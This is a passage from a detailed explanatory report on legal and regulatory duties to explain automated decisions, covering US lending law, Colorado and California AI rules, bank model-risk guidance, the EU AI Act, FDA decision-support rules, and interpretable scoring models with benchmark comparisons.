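The larger change may be in enforcement. The CFPB said it would limit its enforcement to what statutes require, and noted that its responsibilities overlap with those of the Federal Trade Commission, the Department of Justice, bank regulators and the states. Applicants can also sue lenders under ECOA, and the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) has published advice for lawyers on using the withdrawn interpretations in such cases. A judge may still find the circular's reasoning persuasive, but the lender can argue that the CFPB no longer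 endorses it.

### The 2026 changes to Regulation B

The CFPB has since amended Regulation B, effective 21 July 2026. The three changes listed in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, by the law firm Cooley, do not alter the duty to give reasons. The amended regulation no longer recognises claims of disparate impact, meaning claims that a neutral-looking practice harms a protected group. It also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying and restricts lending programmes designed for disadvantaged groups.

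The amendments to the regulation affect how much the required reasons can do to combat discrimination, which was one of the original purposes of requiring them. A notice that gives "length of residence" as the reason can't show the applicant that this factor excludes far more people from one ethnic group than from another. Proving that takes data on many applicants, and under the amended regulation the proof would no longer establish a violation unless it helped to show intentional discrimination. NCLC reports that a lawsuit in the federal court for the District of Columbia seeks to strike down the new rule.

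### Colorado's replacement for its 2024 AI law

Outside credit, federal law mostly requires less. An employer or landlord who rejects someone because of a background report must tell the person so and name the company that supplied the report, but the Fair Credit Reporting Act does not require them to give their reasons. Colorado tried to fill this gap with a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The governor signed the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on 14 May 2026, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026).

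The new act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers "consequential decisions" in education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that it applies when a system's output helps to "make, guide or assist" such a decision and materially influences it. To be material, the output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome. The act would normally cover a decision by a loan officer who sees the 24% and weighs it against the rest of the file, although European law might not treat that decision as solely automated.

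Before using the system, the deployer must give clear notice of this and say how to get more information. A prominent public notice is enough. After an adverse outcome, the deployer must send the person a plain-language description of the decision and the system's role in it, and explain the person's rights. 葉 (2026), in *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*, reports for a Taiwanese news site that the deployer has 30 days to do this. The person can then ask for more information, correct inaccurate personal data, and request "meaningful human review" and reconsideration.

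An adverse outcome under Colorado's act includes materially less favourable terms. An applicant in Colorado who accepts a more expensive loan could therefore be entitled to a description of the decision, even though Regulation B would not require the lender to give reasons.

The right to correct data applies to facts, and Zweifel-Keegan notes that people cannot use it to correct opinions, predictions or scores. Our applicant could have the stranger's debt removed but could not demand that the lender change 24% to 14%. Unless the lender chose to recalculate the score, the applicant would have to ask for human review to get the decision reconsidered.

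The 2024 law would have required deployers to disclose more after an adverse decision: the principal reason or reasons, how and to what degree the AI system contributed, what type of data the system processed, and where the data came from. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the elements that the new act omits include detailed consumer disclosures, compulsory impact assessments, and a duty of reasonable care.

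The difference matters most outside lending. A landlord might write, "We declined your application. Software estimated how likely you were to pay the rent on time, and we followed its recommendation." This describes the decision and the software's role but gives the applicant nothing to dispute. The notice would clearly have failed under the 2024 law. Whether it is enough under the new law depends on how strictly the attorney general and the courts read "description". A refused borrower is better off because ECOA requires the lender to give its principal reasons, whatever Colorado law says.

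### The attorney general's rules and the objections to them

The act requires Colorado's attorney general to set the details by rule. Draft rules appeared on 11 August 2026. Byte Back (2026), a law blog, reports that they proposed detailed standards for when AI materially influences a decision, what the later disclosure must contain, and what human review requires. A revised draft followed on 6 October, and the attorney general held a public hearing on 26 October.

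Colorado has now adopted the rules. According to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), they count loan servicing and debt collection as financial services, so the act can cover decisions about existing accounts as well as new applications. They also set out when a company may decline a request for human review. Davis Polk had described the January start as conditional on the attorney general finishing the rules by then, and their adoption meets that condition.

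Businesses objected mainly to the timetable. The attorney general's office had said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) replied for the US Chamber of Commerce that this statement is not binding and does not define "egregious." The Chamber asked for at least twelve months after publication or, failing that, for the rules to include the enforcement policy and a chance to correct violations. It also asked for a narrower presumption about when a system materially influences a decision, and for an estimate of compliance costs.

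The Chamber is right that companies can't plan around a promise of discretion. But 葉 reports that until 2030 the act gives companies 60 days to correct a violation, unless it is intentional or repeated, so an honest first mistake need not be very costly. The dispute is then over the meaning of "repeated", which the Chamber argued should cover systemic or uncorrected failures, not isolated errors. The definition matters to a lender that sends thousands of notices from one faulty template.

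At the hearing, banking and technology groups also warned of conflicts with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. This is a practical concern for lenders because one refusal can now require a statement of reasons under ECOA, a credit-score notice and a Colorado description, each with different contents. By contrast, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay asked for stronger rules.

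Individuals have less recourse under this act than under ECOA because they can't sue. Only the attorney general can enforce it. A tenant who receives an uninformative description can complain to the attorney general's office, but the office may not act.

The AI company xAI sued in April 2026 to challenge Colorado's 2024 law, and *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported in October that enforcement was suspended. But the new act has replaced that law, and the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* still gives 1 January 2027 as the start date. A deployer that ignored the act in the hope that the suspension would continue would be taking a considerable risk.

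### California's rules

California's rules on automated decisions apply from the same day. They are part of the state's consumer privacy law and cover fewer organisations than Colorado's act. According to Zweifel-Keegan, they cover a business only if it has more than about $28 million in annual revenue, handles the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earns most of its revenue from selling or sharing personal data. Colorado's act has no such thresholds and also applies to nonprofits.

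Our lender could also largely escape the California rules because the state's privacy law exempts personal data already covered by the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which includes most of what a lender collects about a loan applicant. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) notes that Colorado's act covers various kinds of data that California exempts, and predicts that Colorado's rules will therefore influence AI policy more widely.

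Whether California's rules apply to employers, landlords, schools and clinics depends mainly on how much a human does. The rules apply when a system substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that the business uses its output without human involvement. A reviewer counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A recruiter who rejects everyone the software ranks low, without opening their applications, would not count as involved. If the recruiter reads the applications and sometimes disagrees with the ranking, they probably would, and the employer would then owe the rejected candidates nothing under these rules. Colorado would still require a description if the ranking materially influenced the outcome.

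Where the rules apply, they give people more information than Colorado's act does. Before collecting the data, the business must say what kinds of personal data affect the output, how it uses the output, what part a human plays, and what happens to people who opt out. Afterwards, anyone who asks can learn the system's purpose, how it processed their data, the specific output about them, and how the business used it. A candidate who got 62 out of 100 from the software could therefore learn that score, whereas Regulation B gives a refused borrower no right to learn the 24%.

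The business must also let people opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a human who can overturn it. One exception is that an employer need not offer either if it uses the system only to assess whether candidates can do the job, and the system works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. Employers will claim this exception for many hiring tools. The rules don't cover correcting data used in automated decisions, although the underlying privacy law includes a general right of correction.

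### Decisions by public bodies

The US Constitution adds a duty that applies only to government. A public body may not take away someone's liberty or property without due process of law, and a public job can count as property if the employer may end it only for good cause. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal court in Texas considered how this duty applies when the grounds for ending a job come from a secret model.

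The school district rated its teachers partly with a statistical system called EVAAS, which estimated each teacher's effect on pupils' test results. The district cited low scores as a reason to end teachers' contracts. SAS, a private company, ran the system and kept its source code and other details as trade secrets. Teachers received their scores and some general information about the method, but their own expert could not reproduce the scores from what the company disclosed.

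The district argued that this was enough, but the court refused to dismiss the teachers' claim that the procedure was unfair. It noted that a score could be wrong because of anything from a data-entry mistake to a fault in the code, and that teachers had no meaningful way to find out. Even if someone found a mistake, the district would not promptly correct it, because recalculating one teacher's score could change everyone else's. The court did not order SAS to reveal its secrets. It said that if a public body's secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy of using it. The teachers lost their other constitutional claims, including one that the ratings were irrational.

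On this reasoning, due process required giving the Houston teachers enough information to check the arithmetic behind their scores. Regulation B, which entitles a refused borrower to reasons, does not require this, and neither does the Court of Justice, which entitled CK, the Austrian phone customer, to an intelligible explanation. A clear summary of how EVAAS worked would not have helped a teacher whose pupils' results had been assigned to another teacher.

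The case is a limited precedent. One trial court ruled that the claim could go forward, and the parties settled later that year. The district agreed not to use the scores to dismiss teachers while the scores remained unverifiable. The reasoning also does not extend to private lenders or employers, because due process binds only public bodies.

### Brazil, China and South Korea

Brazil, China and South Korea have rules closer to the GDPR than to Regulation B. Brazil's data protection law lets people request a review of decisions based solely on automated processing, expressly including those that define their credit profile. The organisation must explain its criteria and procedures on request. It may withhold trade secrets, but the data protection authority can then audit the system for discrimination. The law doesn't require a human to carry out the review. China's Personal Information Protection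 Law lets people demand an explanation of an automated decision that has a major effect on their rights and interests, and refuse a decision made by automated means alone. South Korea has had a similar general right for fully automated decisions since March 2024. Its credit information law goes further by letting borrowers ask for the result of an automated credit assessment, its main criteria and an outline of the data behind it, then submit favourable information and ask for a recalculation.

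## What supervisors and professional users must be able to understand

A lender can give a refused applicant accurate reasons even if nobody at the lender knows whether the model is sound. The notice might correctly give existing debts as the main reason for the 24%, even though the model wrongly counts debts the applicant has already repaid. A second kind of duty therefore concerns what the people who check or use a system can understand. These people include validators and examiners at banks, loan officers and doctors. Much of this duty is binding law in the EU, but most of it is only advice for US banks.

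### Model-risk guidance for US banks

On 17 April 2026 the three federal bank supervisors replaced their guidance on model risk: the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Model risk is the risk that a bank loses money because a model is faulty or misused. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance as SR 26-2, and the OCC issued it as Bulletin 2026-13.

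The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) refers directly to explainability only once, in a passage on "conceptual soundness", the part of validation that assesses a model's design, assumptions and data. The agencies write that examining the theory behind a model may be important for some models, but that "interpretability measures" or a comparison with other models may be more practical for others. They don't define these measures or set a standard for the results.

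Our lender's validator could check a points table by reading the points for each answer and asking whether they make sense. If the model used hundreds of decision trees, the validator might instead raise the debts in a set of test applications and check that the predicted risk rises too.

Outcomes analysis, another part of validation, compares a model's predictions with what happened. It is weakest for refused applicants, because the lender seldom learns whether they would have repaid. For these applicants, the validator has to rely more on understanding how the model reaches its estimates.

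The agencies also describe "effective challenge" as part of sound practice, meaning critical analysis by people with enough expertise, independence and influence to get a model changed. This is difficult if the model is opaque. A vendor may withhold the code, data or method behind a model it sells to a bank, but the agencies still expect the bank to understand the model's design and performance.

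The guidance may also apply to the reasons lenders give applicants. It defines a model as a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into quantitative estimates. A post-hoc method that calculates how many percentage points each fact added to the 24% arguably fits this definition. If so, sound practice would include validating that method too. The CFPB said something similar in a 2022 circular that has since been withdrawn.

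### What the agencies withdrew and left out

The new text replaced the agencies' main guidance of 2011 and a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering. The OCC's accompanying bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also rescinded a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring and the model-risk booklet in the OCC's handbook for examiners.

The 2021 booklet was more explicit about explainability than the text that replaced it. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, it defined explainability as the extent to which bank staff reasonably understand an AI system's processes and outcomes. If a model's conceptual soundness was hard to evaluate, the bank had to determine whether it was explainable enough for its use. Examiners were also supposed to check whether the bank's risk ratings took explainability into account.

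The new guidance has other weaknesses. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or unsafe or unsound practices. They also define model risk as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences. If a lender wrongly refuses a good borrower, its lost interest fits that definition more easily than the harm to the borrower.

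The guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions with some independence. The agencies call both "novel and rapidly evolving" and leave each bank to choose suitable controls. If our lender used a language model to summarise payslips for its officers, the guidance would cover the model that produced the 24% but not the one that wrote the summary. In April the agencies said they planned to ask for public input on banks' use of AI, including these systems.

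### The OCC's framework for "super intelligence"

The OCC addressed part of this gap on 4 November 2026 with Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026), which introduced a framework for its examiners. Following a recent executive order, the OCC (2026) uses "super intelligence" for the technologies previously called AI, together with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The name is misleading because the framework is not about machines that surpass humans. It is mainly for generative and agentic systems, and the April guidance still applies to ordinary scoring models. The framework would be more relevant if our lender let an AI agent gather an applicant's documents and decide on the loan.

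Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary of the framework, lists explainability among the factors a bank could use to classify a system's risk, along with the consequences of a decision, whether the bank can reverse it, and how independently the system acts. According to the framework, opacity can make it harder to explain an outcome or notice a breach of the law, but the bank's legal obligations stay the same.

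The OCC would have examiners look mainly at what happens if a system fails, not at how sophisticated it is. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents. This is reasonable, since a person could read every rule in the first system and still lose money because of it. But it also means a bank could respond to the risks of an opaque lending agent with closer human oversight instead of a better explanation.

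The framework creates no new requirements for banks. It may still affect what they do, because banks typically follow such guidance closely (Schroeder, 2026, *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*, Reuters).

Better Markets, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objects that the framework does not address the risk of AI rejecting creditworthy applicants without a clear reason. It also objects that the framework leaves banks to decide for themselves how AI affects fair lending (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*, 2026). Evan LeFlore, the group's director of AI, asked how a bank that can't explain a refusal can claim that its processes are credible.

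ECOA already requires US lenders to give specific and accurate reasons for adverse credit decisions, whatever the OCC tells its examiners. Better Markets' call for a guaranteed explanation of every adverse AI decision would therefore add less than it seems to. The stronger complaint is that the OCC could have told examiners to test whether the stated reasons are the real ones. Applicants can't check this, but an examiner with access to the model could. Better Markets' other proposal, independent audits of lending models, would address this problem more directly.

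Phillip Basil, also of Better Markets, further criticized the framework for omitting the principle that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible for a bank's risks, and for being inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk. Both criticisms have some merit. According to Morrison Foerster, the framework says only that boards "may" set an appetite for AI risk and assign responsibilities. Elsewhere, the OCC tells examiners that banks need no separate AI risk appetite and that AI is not a distinct category. A bank could satisfy both passages, but they would give it little help in deciding what limits to set.

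### What deployers and overseers must understand under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the provider of a high-risk system. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A lender that builds and uses its own credit model is therefore both provider and deployer.

Article 13 requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that cover, among other things, the system's purpose, accuracy, known limitations and arrangements for human oversight. Where relevant, the instructions must describe features that help explain the output.

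A user can interpret an output without understanding how the model produced it. To interpret the 24%, a loan officer needs to know what counts as default and over what period, how well calibrated the model is, and which kinds of applicants were scarce in its data. The officer could know all of this even if the model had hundreds of trees, so Article 13 doesn't oblige lenders to use inherently interpretable models. The officer may need to know more than this, however, to judge whether the 24% is right for a particular applicant.

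Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people who oversee it can understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

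An officer could take a course on automation bias, describe the bias accurately, and still approve every recommendation because there are 80 more files to get through. The article does not set a minimum rate of overrides or require proof that overseers catch errors. To find out whether oversight worked, a supervisor would have to check what officers did with the recommendations that turned out to be wrong.

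These duties are among those postponed to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses such as credit scoring. Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* gives a later date, 2 August 2028, for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. The dates are fixed, so companies will have to comply even if the technical standards meant to help them aren't ready.

### When a clinician can review the basis of a recommendation

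US law makes understanding a condition for medical software to avoid regulation. Since 2016, the law has excluded software that supports clinical decisions from the definition of a medical device if it meets four criteria. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not regulate software as a device if it meets all four.

The fourth criterion, quoted in Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, is that the software is intended to let health professionals "independently review the basis" for its recommendations. This is meant to keep them from relying primarily on the software when they diagnose or treat a patient. A developer can still sell software that fails this test, but must follow the FDA's rules for devices. An opaque system can therefore reach patients, with the regulator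 examining it in ways that individual doctors can't.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies the criteria. The FDA issued this guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced it with a new version on 29 January, according to Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026). The law firm Frier Levitt reports that, for the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended use, intended patients and required inputs, and describe in plain language how the developer built and validated the algorithm.

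Suppose software recommends a blood thinner for a patient. If it shows the patient's kidney function and the clinical guideline it applied, the doctor can check both and may notice that the kidney result is a year old. A description of how the developer validated the algorithm helps the doctor judge whether the software suits this kind of patient, but by itself it doesn't explain why this patient should have the drug.

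A doctor also needs time to review an explanation. The FDA used to discuss urgent decisions under its third criterion, which concerns the kind of recommendation the software makes, and has now added them to the fourth. The National Law Review notes that the agency will consider how urgent the decision is and how far the software automates it. A full explanation would then do little to help a developer whose software advises on patients who might die within minutes, since the doctor could not realistically read it. But Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA still hasn't defined "time-critical", so developers can't be sure whether it covers, for example, a decision that takes an hour.

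The exemption applies only to software for health professionals. A developer can't avoid device regulation by giving the same explanation to patients, however clear it is.

### Whether other safeguards can replace an explanation

Under the FDA's approach, regulation provides some of the checking that would otherwise come from a doctor's review. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues consider a similar trade-off for banks and insurers in a 2025 paper. They wrote it at the Financial Stability Institute, the part of the Bank for International Settlements that helps supervisors apply international standards, but it presents their own views, not rules.

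Existing guidance usually asks firms to apply more scrutiny to riskier models. Complexity makes a model riskier, so firms have to give the most thorough explanations for the models they are least able to explain. Models from outside suppliers make this harder. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, half of the responding firms said they only partly understood the AI technologies they used, because of third-party models. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates requires firms to treat a third-party model as unfit for purpose if they don't fully understand it.

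Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest a more flexible approach. For critical activities, supervisors could require either inherently explainable models or sufficiently informative explanation techniques, probably several together, since each technique has weaknesses. Supervisors could also require developers to justify a complex model by showing how much better it performs than simpler ones under a range of conditions.

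They would also let supervisors waive part of the explainability standard, but only if the model performed "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler models and fell only slightly short of the standard. Supervisors would take into account how risky the use was. In return, the firm would need safeguards such as frequent tests of whether the outputs are stable, continuous monitoring, better control of data and more human oversight. It might also need automatic "circuit breakers" that stop the model in extreme conditions. If a failure could seriously harm customers or the firm, the firm would have to be ready to stop using the model quickly.

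The paper is more cautious about models that calculate how much capital a bank must hold against losses. It suggests allowing complex models only for certain exposures, or setting a stricter floor under the result. An undetected mistake in an opaque model could then not lower the bank's capital requirement below that floor.

The case for waivers is that a ban could deprive banks of models that predict losses better, which would also hurt customers. But most of these safeguards test whether a model works and don't explain why it gives a particular answer. Repeated testing could show that our applicant's file always produces 24%, and monitoring could show that similar borrowers default at about that rate, but neither would reveal that the file contains a stranger's debt. Human oversight might reveal it, but only if the officer has enough information to question the score.

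A lender with a waiver from a bank supervisor would still have a separate duty to give applicants reasons. The waiver would therefore be more useful for a capital model, which makes no decision about an individual, than for a model that refuses loans. The paper also acknowledges a dissenting view, from Canada's banking supervisor and the Global Risk Institute, that complex models may not always predict better than interpretable ones. Where a complex model doesn't predict better, the lender has no case for a waiver and can use the simpler model.

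## Using a model that can be read directly

A lender can avoid having to explain a black box by using a model whose workings a person can follow. The main choices are points-based scorecards, small decision trees and generalised additive models. The calculation that produces the probability also supplies the reasons for it, so the lender needs no separate explanation method. These models may be less accurate than a black box, though researchers disagree about how much.

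### Scorecards and logistic regression

A scorecard is the kind of points table described earlier. Lenders often derive the points from logistic regression, which works with the log-odds of default. If *p* is the probability of default, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A 50% chance has log-odds of 0, and smaller chances have negative log-odds. The formula is

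log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*ₖ*x*ₖ.

Each *x* is an input, and each *b* is a weight estimated from past loans. In the simplest scorecard, *x* is 1 if a fact applies to the applicant and 0 if it doesn't. The intercept, *b*₀, is then the log-odds for a baseline applicant, to whom none of the facts apply.

Suppose our lender's scorecard treats the applicant like this:

| Item | Log-odds |
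|---|---|
| Intercept | −3.2 |
| Balances above 80% of credit limits | +0.8 |
| Missed payment in the past year | +1.0 |
| Credit history under two years | +0.3 |
| Total | −1.1 |

To turn the total back into a probability, the lender calculates 1/(1 + *e*^1.1), which is about 25%. (The weights are rounded, so this differs slightly from the 24% used so far.) The lender can then remove one fact at a time and repeat the sum:

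| Fact removed | New total | Predicted chance of default | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| High balances | −1.9 | 13% | Approve |
| Missed payment | −2.1 | 11% | Approve |
| Short credit history | −1.4 | 20% | Refuse |

Removing either the high balances or the missed payment would have been enough for the applicant to get the loan. The short credit history also raised the score, but removing it alone would not have changed the decision. This explanation is exact because it uses the same numbers that the lender's software added up.

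These contributions are exact in log-odds but not in percentage points. A missed payment always adds 1.0 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds of default by about 2.7. That raises the risk from 4% to 10% for someone with no other risk factors, and from 11% to 25% for our applicant. To divide the 25% itself among the three facts, a lender has to choose a rule, such as Shapley values, which the next section explains.

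The reasons are also exact only about how the model calculates the score, and the data it uses may be wrong. If the missed payment was recorded by mistake, the scorecard still adds 1.0, but anyone with the table could work out that correcting the record would reverse the decision.

### Sparse decision trees

A decision tree uses a series of yes-or-no questions to sort people into groups, called leaves, each with its own default rate. Our lender's tree might first check whether the applicant missed a payment in the past year and then whether their balances exceed 80% of their limits. If both answers are yes, and 25% of past borrowers in that leaf defaulted, the applicant's predicted risk is 25%, and the two answers are the reasons. A tree can also capture combinations that the scorecard above cannot, such as high balances that matter only for people who have missed a payment. But everyone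 in a leaf gets the same probability, so a tree with eight leaves can give at most eight different probabilities.

A sparse tree is one with few questions. Older methods such as CART, from 1984, pick questions one at a time without looking ahead, and may use many more than they need. Newer ones search for the best tree overall. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, writes the goal as minimising

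(share of past cases misclassified) + λ × (size of the model),

where size could be the number of leaves. The number λ is the price of complexity. If it is 0.01, the algorithm adds a leaf only when this reduces the error rate by at least 1 percentage point.

Finding an accurate model that is simple enough to read directly is a hard computational problem, but researchers can now often solve it. Rudin describes an algorithm that took under a minute to find the best list of if-then rules for predicting rearrest in a Florida county. The list had three rules, based on age, sex and previous offences. It was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool used in US courts that needs more than 130 inputs.

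### Generalised additive models

Logistic regression assumes that each extra unit of an input changes the log-odds by the same amount. This is often unrealistic. The risk of reoffending, for example, falls with age and then levels off, as Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, points out. A generalised additive model replaces each weight with a curve:

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₖ(*x*ₖ).

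The curve for balances might be flat up to 30% of the credit limit, rise steeply to 90%, and then flatten again. To explain a score, the lender reads one value off each curve and adds the values, so the reasons are as exact as a scorecard's.

An explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a popular model of this kind. The training algorithm cycles through the inputs many times, one at a time. At each step it fits a very small decision tree to one input to correct part of the remaining error. It then adds up each input's trees to produce that input's curve. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes InterpretML, the free software for building EBMs, and reports that EBMs perform competitively with black-box models on common test datasets.

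An EBM can also include terms for pairs of inputs, such as balances and missed payments. These terms usually make the model more accurate but harder to read. If a pair term adds 0.4 to the log-odds, the lender can't tell from the formula how much of the 0.4 to attribute to each input.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

In a 2018 paper, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019, Rudin argues that organisations should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use readable models instead. Her central argument is that post-hoc explanations may not be faithful to the original model. Many are simpler models that imitate it. An organisation could replace the black box with an imitation that always matched it, but an imitation that matches 90% of the time is wrong about the black box's decision for one person in ten.

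Even a model that closely imitates another can rely on inputs the original doesn't use. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS that depended on race, and alleged that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend only on things correlated with race, such as age and criminal history. In that case, the explanation "you scored high because of your race" would match the tool's output fairly well but misdescribe how it works.

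This is a strong argument against imitations, but it doesn't apply to every explanation. A lender can run a black box again without the applicant's debts and truthfully report that the score fell to 14%. Rudin objects to such counterfactual explanations for other reasons, including that the smallest change that matters may differ from person to person, which makes the explanations less useful but not false.

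Her other arguments are more practical. A judge who uses COMPAS has to combine the score with the seriousness of the current charge, which the tool ignores, and may not know that it ignores it. A loan officer who can read the scorecard would see at once that it leaves out the applicant's new salary. Long forms also invite mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, then about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error. (This counts against models with many inputs, whether or not people can read them.)

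Rudin thinks companies prefer black boxes partly because customers won't pay for each prediction from a three-rule model that anyone can copy. She therefore suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker version of her proposal would only require organisations to report how accurate readable models are on the same task.

### Why a simple model might be just as accurate

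Both proposals assume that readable models can often match black boxes. Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must conflict, at least for structured data with meaningful inputs, such as a lender's records. Her explanation relies on what the statistician Leo Breiman named the Rashomon effect in 2001, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Many different models can fit the same data about equally well. *Can we Agree?* (2023) defines the set of these models, the Rashomon set, as

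*R* = {*f* in *F* such that *L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(*f*\*) + ε}.

Here *F* is the family of models under consideration, *L*(*f*) is the error of model *f* on the training data, *f*\* is the best model, and ε is the extra error we are willing to accept.

Loan defaults are noisy, meaning that two people with identical files can have different outcomes. According to Rudin's 2025 paper, noise makes complex models generalise worse, which pushes the modeller towards simpler families, where a larger share of the models perform about equally well. If the set of models that perform about equally well, called the Rashomon set, is large, it probably contains a simple model, because a simple function often lies close to a complicated one. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) proves versions of this under assumptions that a lender can't easily check on its own data. *Interpretable Machine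 Learning* (2021) suggests training several very different kinds of model as a rough test. If they all perform about the same, an equally accurate simple model may well exist.

The idea fits what some credit modellers found decades ago. Bruce Hoadley, who designed scoring models at Fair Isaac (now FICO), told Breiman that his models with 27 to 36 characteristics all performed equally well on test data. His scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 connection weights.

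The Rashomon effect also creates a problem for readable models. Equally accurate scorecards may rely on different inputs. Using one, the lender might refuse our applicant mainly for the missed payment, and using another, mainly for the balances. Using a third, it might approve the loan. The reasons read from each scorecard would be exact, but they would depend on which scorecard the lender happened to choose.

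### The FICO home-equity data

In 2018 FICO held a contest for explainable models using real applications for home equity lines of credit. *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring* (2020) describes the data as 10,459 cases with 23 inputs from credit-bureau records. Contestants had to predict whether the borrower would be more than 90 days overdue at any time within 24 months.

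*AI Explainability 360* (2021) reports that a model with two rules, each with three conditions, predicted this correctly 72% of the time. The best model of any kind was right about 74% of the time. Rudin and her colleagues report in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) that their own readable model lost no accuracy. Most entrants nevertheless built black-box models and explained them.

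So on this dataset, using two rules reduced accuracy by about 2 percentage points, or 200 more mistakes per 10,000 applicants, while a richer readable model lost no accuracy. But this is only one dataset, with fairly few inputs that someone had already prepared. The team's original contest entry, *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), left open whether the same holds elsewhere in finance.

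### Accuracy on recent benchmarks

Larger comparisons give a more mixed picture. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, tested 16 kinds of model on 51 datasets of ordinary tables. For yes-or-no outcomes they mostly used a measure called AUC. An AUC of 0.865 means that if we pick one person who defaulted and one who didn't, the model gives the defaulter the higher risk 86.5% of the time. These are some of their results after tuning:

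| Task | Logistic regression | EBM | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious late payment on credit | 0.841 | 0.865 | 0.867 |
| Good or bad customer | 0.736 | 0.748 | 0.748 (the EBM) |
| Hospital readmission with diabetes | 0.648 | 0.665 | 0.673 |
| Approval of employees' access requests | 0.851 | 0.842 | 0.883 |

On the credit task, the EBM ranked only about 2 fewer pairs in 1,000 correctly than the best methods, while plain logistic regression ranked 26 fewer. A carefully built scorecard, which divides each input into ranges, might have closed some of that gap. On access requests, the EBM was far behind. Each EBM in these tests was an average of several EBMs, which is probably a little more accurate than a single one and harder to read.

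The gap can be much wider when the inputs largely determine the outcome, as we would expect from Rudin's theory. In a TabArena task to predict how loud an airfoil is in a wind tunnel, the EBM's typical error was 80% larger than the best method's.

Since then, black boxes have improved. Tabular foundation models are neural networks that a developer trains in advance, mostly on millions of artificial tables. The lender supplies its past loans as examples, and the network predicts the outcome of new ones without further training. These models have no list of weights for an applicant to check, and each prediction can depend on all the past loans supplied. *TabTune* (2025), which presents software for using these models, puts their accuracy typically 2–4 percentage points above that of boosted trees, the previous leaders.

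*TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the TabArena leaderboard as of October 2026. The leaderboard uses Elo ratings, as in chess, where a 400-point lead means winning about 91% of the time. On classification tasks, the leading foundation model, LimiX-2, scored 1,929. LightGBM, a boosted-tree method, scored 1,416, EBMs 1,302 and linear models 1,070. LimiX-2 would therefore beat an EBM on about 97% of datasets, and LightGBM would beat one on about 66%.

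Elo counts wins regardless of margin, but the same leaderboard also records how far each method fell short of the best one on each dataset. The average shortfall was 22% for EBMs, 19% for LightGBM and 4% for LimiX-2. On average, EBMs therefore perform slightly worse than boosted trees and considerably worse than the best foundation models.

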